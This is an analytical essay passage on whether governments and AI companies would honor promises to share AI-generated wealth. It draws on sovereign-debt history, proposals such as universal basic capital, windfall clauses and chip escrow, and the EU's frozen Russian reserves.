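Philanthropy gives people no influence over what they receive. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government, gives them influence only through voting. A sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns shares and pays out the dividends, gives somewhat more, because the state can vote as a shareholder and still gets its dividends if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital goes further by having people own the shares themselves. The strongest form gives each citizen some physical equipment and a "kill switch" that can shut it down or destroy it. Trammell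 and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish, but it would let people withdraw their machines from production much as workers withdraw their labor in a strike.

Of these steps, moving from a public fund to personal shares adds the most protection against a broken promise. A state that pays from a fund has to keep deciding to pay, and Alaska has for years paid less than its formula requires while its fund stayed intact. A state that wants to take back shares has to tax or seize them, which people notice. Kill switches would add a threat, but creditors in Bulow and Rogoff's bargaining model never collect more than the damage they can do. This suggests that the switches would protect payments only up to the value of the output they could stop.

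Trammell and Ho also ask why the state shouldn't just hand out cash and let people buy shares. One answer is that many people would save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. Another is that widespread ownership protects everyone, since a few owners of self-replicating drones might otherwise come to dominate the rest. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

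### Sharing AI profits with other countries

Most of these plans cover only a country's own residents. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, looks at ways to send some of the money abroad. Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid. Companies and governments could pay into a multilateral fund that makes grants. A group of governments could set up a version of an "AI Growth Bond", which despite its name would buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers and distribute the dividends internationally. Its value would rise with the companies' value, so it would partly insure poorer countries against disruption caused by AI.

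Companies could promise the money themselves. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, an AI company would commit in advance to donating part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI started with a similar rule, which capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues note that by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to attract investors. Companies can easily make such promises while a windfall is unlikely, but they face more pressure to drop them as it becomes more likely.

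Foreign aid also has a discouraging record, with only five of 31 rich donor countries meeting the United Nations target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. Dennis and colleagues add that a leading state could use payments to pressure the countries that receive them. Of their options, the fund that owns shares seems the safest for recipients, because the companies' home government would have to act deliberately to stop its dividends, whereas aid can shrink in any annual budget.

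### The need to borrow

Earlier debtors had four main reasons to keep paying. They needed to borrow, others could impose sanctions on them, the regime that made the promise was often still in power, and they depended on their voters, workers and soldiers. AI could change all of these, and some of the changes would help creditors.

Very fast growth might end a state's need for lenders, as Eaton and Gersovitz's model implies. But a government that can commandeer AI may not receive much of the income from it. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital harder to tax, since robot factories could operate almost anywhere. In their example, an investor has equal holdings in two countries, and one raises its taxes, so all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country takes around a decade to hold twice as much capital as the high-tax one. If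 capital earns 100 percent, that takes no more than a year.

A government in this position could not easily tax AI to pay its old debts, so it might need lenders for longer than its country's wealth suggests. That would give it a reason to protect its credit, but also less money to pay with. If it took over the AI companies, it would have the money to pay but little need to borrow. A government's need to borrow therefore protects creditors best while AI stays in private hands.

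### Exposure to sanctions

Trammell and Patel think that the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and could then threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it. For example, a country that produces a quarter of the world's output and grows by 30 percent a year while the others grow by 3 percent would overtake all of them together in less than five years.

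In the years before that, though, the leading state might be more exposed to attack than usual. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that rivals who expected the United States to gain overwhelming power from AI might start a war to prevent it. They also doubt that any state could gain such power, because it would have to make retaliation by nuclear-armed rivals almost harmless. A leading state that feared a preventive attack would want to look trustworthy, and they cite research finding that a reputation for restraint makes a state's assurances more believable. Paying foreign creditors on time would be a cheap way to add to that reputation.

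This protection covers some creditors better than others. Rivals might go to war if they feared for their survival, but they would be unlikely to do so over a missed dividend. A small country with a treaty share of AI profits would have to rely on trade sanctions, which would be the first means of enforcement to weaken as the leading state grew.

### Voters, workers and soldiers

The history of the Industrial Revolution supports Mowshowitz's fear that people will lose their leverage once AIs do the work. Factory work brought people into cities, where they learned to read, organised and went on strike. Elites gave them votes and welfare benefits partly because the economy depended on them. Robots would end that dependence, and a robotic army would make a revolt easier to put down.

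Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already pays large sums to people whose work the economy doesn't much value, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. These payments persist because the rich people who pay their taxes fund the courts that punish those who cheat. Trammell and Ho see no reason in principle why this could not continue indefinitely, though they understand why people want a stronger guarantee. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, since taxing the owners of robots would no longer discourage anyone from working hard.

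This is good evidence that people can be supported without working, but weaker evidence that they can be supported without power. The elderly, for example, vote in large numbers. A better test is how rich states treat people who neither work for them nor vote there, and most rich donor countries give such people less than 0.7 percent of national income. The argument is reasonably comforting for citizens of a democracy that controls AI, but much less so for everyone else.

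Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some power because AI could make destruction easier, for example with engineered viruses. A government would probably respond to such threats with more surveillance before it offered a dividend.

### Continuity of regime

AI might make governments harder to overthrow, which would protect creditors from the kind of upheaval that preceded nearly all their total losses. But a government's intentions can change without a change of regime, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. New people take office, and those already there may want different things once they have overwhelming power. Hitler's government acknowledged the Dawes loan and then cut payments to the bondholders least able to retaliate.

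AI could also help a state bind its future governments. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. A government might instruct the systems that run its treasury to honor certain treaties and refuse orders to stop payment. If each system helped build only successors with the same rule, the promise could outlast the leaders who made it.

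Developers cannot yet make AI systems follow such rules reliably. Patell and Guest also point out that rules nobody can change would be dangerous if someone chose them badly or maliciously. A less ambitious version would let officials override the system, but only in public, which would give creditors some warning.

### Making a promise believable

Patell and Guest mainly ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They do not discuss debts, but creditors have a similar worry, because they might have to collect from a debtor that no longer needs anyone.

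Spending money now to show good faith would not help much, because a state that planned to break its promise would spend it too. Such a state would gain even more from being believed than an honest one would. A public promise is better because it hurts the state only if the state breaks it, but voters may not punish a leader for cheating foreigners when the voters benefit. Other governments can punish a state that cheats only if it still wants to deal with them. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still do some damage to the state's reputation, but probably too little to make the promise credible by itself.

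Escrow, in which the state hands assets to a third party and loses them if it breaks its word, may be more promising. But a deposit that is large today may be trivial to the state once it is much richer. Suppose a treaty promises other countries 1 percent of a state's output every year, and the state deposits 10 percent of its present output. The deposit initially covers ten years of payments. After output quadruples, it covers only two and a half, so the deposit would have to grow with the economy.

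The state would also want its deposit back at some point, and it could wait until then to cheat. Patell and Guest propose using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so it would never need to bring them home. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise, but it would have to act quickly, because a very powerful state might try to take them by force.

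This escrow arrangement would give creditors something close to the collateral that lenders to states have nearly always lacked. It may suit debts better than the promises Patell and Guest had in mind, because a state gains far less by skipping a payment than by defeating its rivals, so a smaller deposit would deter it. Creditors can also see whether they have been paid, whereas rivals would struggle to verify that a state has no secret AI system. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow today.

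### Russia's frozen reserves

Strong states sometimes withhold money that belongs to other governments. The European Union froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and made the freeze indefinite in December 2025. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. It had €204 billion of Russian assets in September 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Euroclear”: Russian assets affect confidence in the EU* (2026) reports that a Commission official told the Parliament the funds would stay frozen until Russia ended the war, paid compensation and stopped posing such a threat.

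The EU already takes much of the income. Euroclear has earned €3.6 billion on the Russian assets so far in 2026, and since July 2024 it has passed €8 billion to the EU to support Ukraine (The Kyiv Independent, *Russia's legal siege over assets continues*, 2026). The European Commission says this income does not belong to Russia. A Belgian legal source quoted by the Russian news agency TASS compared this position to telling a depositor that the interest on her account isn't hers (repeated in Soha, *Uỷ ban châu Âu tiết lộ số tiền thu về*, 2026).

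Russia loses money whatever the legal position. If the €3.6 billion covers nine months, the assets earn about 2.4 percent a year. Ten years without that income would cost Russia about 21 percent of the present value of its claim, even if it then recovered all the principal.

The EU has not taken the principal of the frozen Russian assets. In December 2025 its leaders considered a loan to Ukraine backed by the assets, but Belgium, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia opposed it, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Russie rejette les réparations pour l'Ukraine et fragilise le prêt* (2026). The EU borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead. In November 2026 a Euroclear director told the European Parliament that investors were questioning Europe's commitment to the rule of law, and that using the assets could raise the cost of attracting capital. Euroclear has its own reasons for caution,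 since Russian lawsuits and countermeasures have cost it €233 million this year.

Pressure to use the Russian assets is growing. Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026) reported a new attempt in August. On 27 November, EU leaders failed to agree on a further €45 billion loan, according to The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026), and they plan to discuss it again in mid-December. Senior officials still describe using the assets as the least desired option.

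Russia has found few effective remedies. In May a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank 18.2 trillion rubles, about $225 billion, but the ruling is of little use where courts won't enforce it. In September the central bank challenged the EU regulation that blocks its claim, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear*, 2026).

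Russia is also refusing Ukraine's claim for reparations. Its foreign ministry said on 2 December that Russia would pay none, and the EU has reserved the right to use the frozen assets if Russia does not pay. Britain ended a similar standoff in 1986 by paying its own claimants from old Russian deposits.

The freeze was a response to a war, so it is weak evidence of how a state would treat a creditor at peace with it. The EU's hesitation to seize the principal is more informative. The EU needs investors, which fits the reputation theory, and Belgium fears retaliation, which fits the sanctions theory. A state that needed no outside capital and feared no retaliation would have less reason to hesitate.

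### Charging foreign governments for their bonds

In 2024 the economist Stephen Miran proposed that the United States charge foreign governments for holding its Treasury bonds, or convert those holdings. Either measure would apply to friendly governments as well as enemies.

A charge would work much like Turkey's 1999 tax on bond interest. If a ten-year bond pays the market rate of 4 percent, a yearly fee of 1 percent of face value takes away about 8 percent of the bond's value. A conversion could cost far more, depending on its terms. If a central bank had to swap bonds worth 100 for a hundred-year bond that pays 2 percent, the new bond would be worth about 51 at a market rate of 4 percent, a haircut of 49 percent. If an AI boom then pushed the market rate to 13 percent, the new bond would be worth about 15.

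Governments could try to avoid the fee by selling to private investors, who would not owe it. Broner, Martin and Ventura's account of resale suggests that governments would get a good price if they sold gradually. To prevent this, the United States would have to restrict sales or base the fee on past holdings. Allies that depend on American protection might not sell, just as West Germany promised in 1967 not to ask for gold.

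A measure aimed only at foreign official holders would probably harm American credit less than a general default, because private lenders might not mind it. That makes those holders an attractive target for a state that still needs to borrow.

### Where the comparison with past debtors fails

Most past debtors were short of money when they stopped paying, but needing money also led some debtors to settle. The Soviet Union settled with Britain after its oil income fell, and Argentina settled with its holdouts when it wanted to borrow. A rich state might be less likely to refuse to pay, but also less likely to settle if it did refuse.

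Most of the leading AI systems are also privately owned. Patell and Guest observe that American companies have more motivation and ability than the government to build powerful AI. They cite military contracts, with a ceiling of $200 million, that make the government a customer of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They expect the ties could become closer, and foreign governments may assume that they already are. For now, holders of claims on the US government benefit from AI profits only through the taxes it collects.

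People who want a direct share can buy stock, but many can't afford it or lack access. Trammell and Patel report that 42 percent of Americans own no shares, even indirectly. They also report that private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, held 19 percent of American corporate capital at the latest count, up from 8 percent in 2000.

Past creditors could also wait. Holders of Germany's Dawes bonds got a settlement in 1953, after Germany had lost a war, and British holders of tsarist bonds got a little money after nearly seventy years. In both cases the debtor eventually needed something from the creditors' governments. No earlier creditor had a debtor whose lead over everyone else might become permanent. Such a debtor might never need anything from other governments. Patell and Guest think a permanent lead may be impossible, and that rivals might catch up even if one country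 led for a time. A bondholder could then wait until the lead ended, but someone who depends on a monthly dividend could not go unpaid that long.
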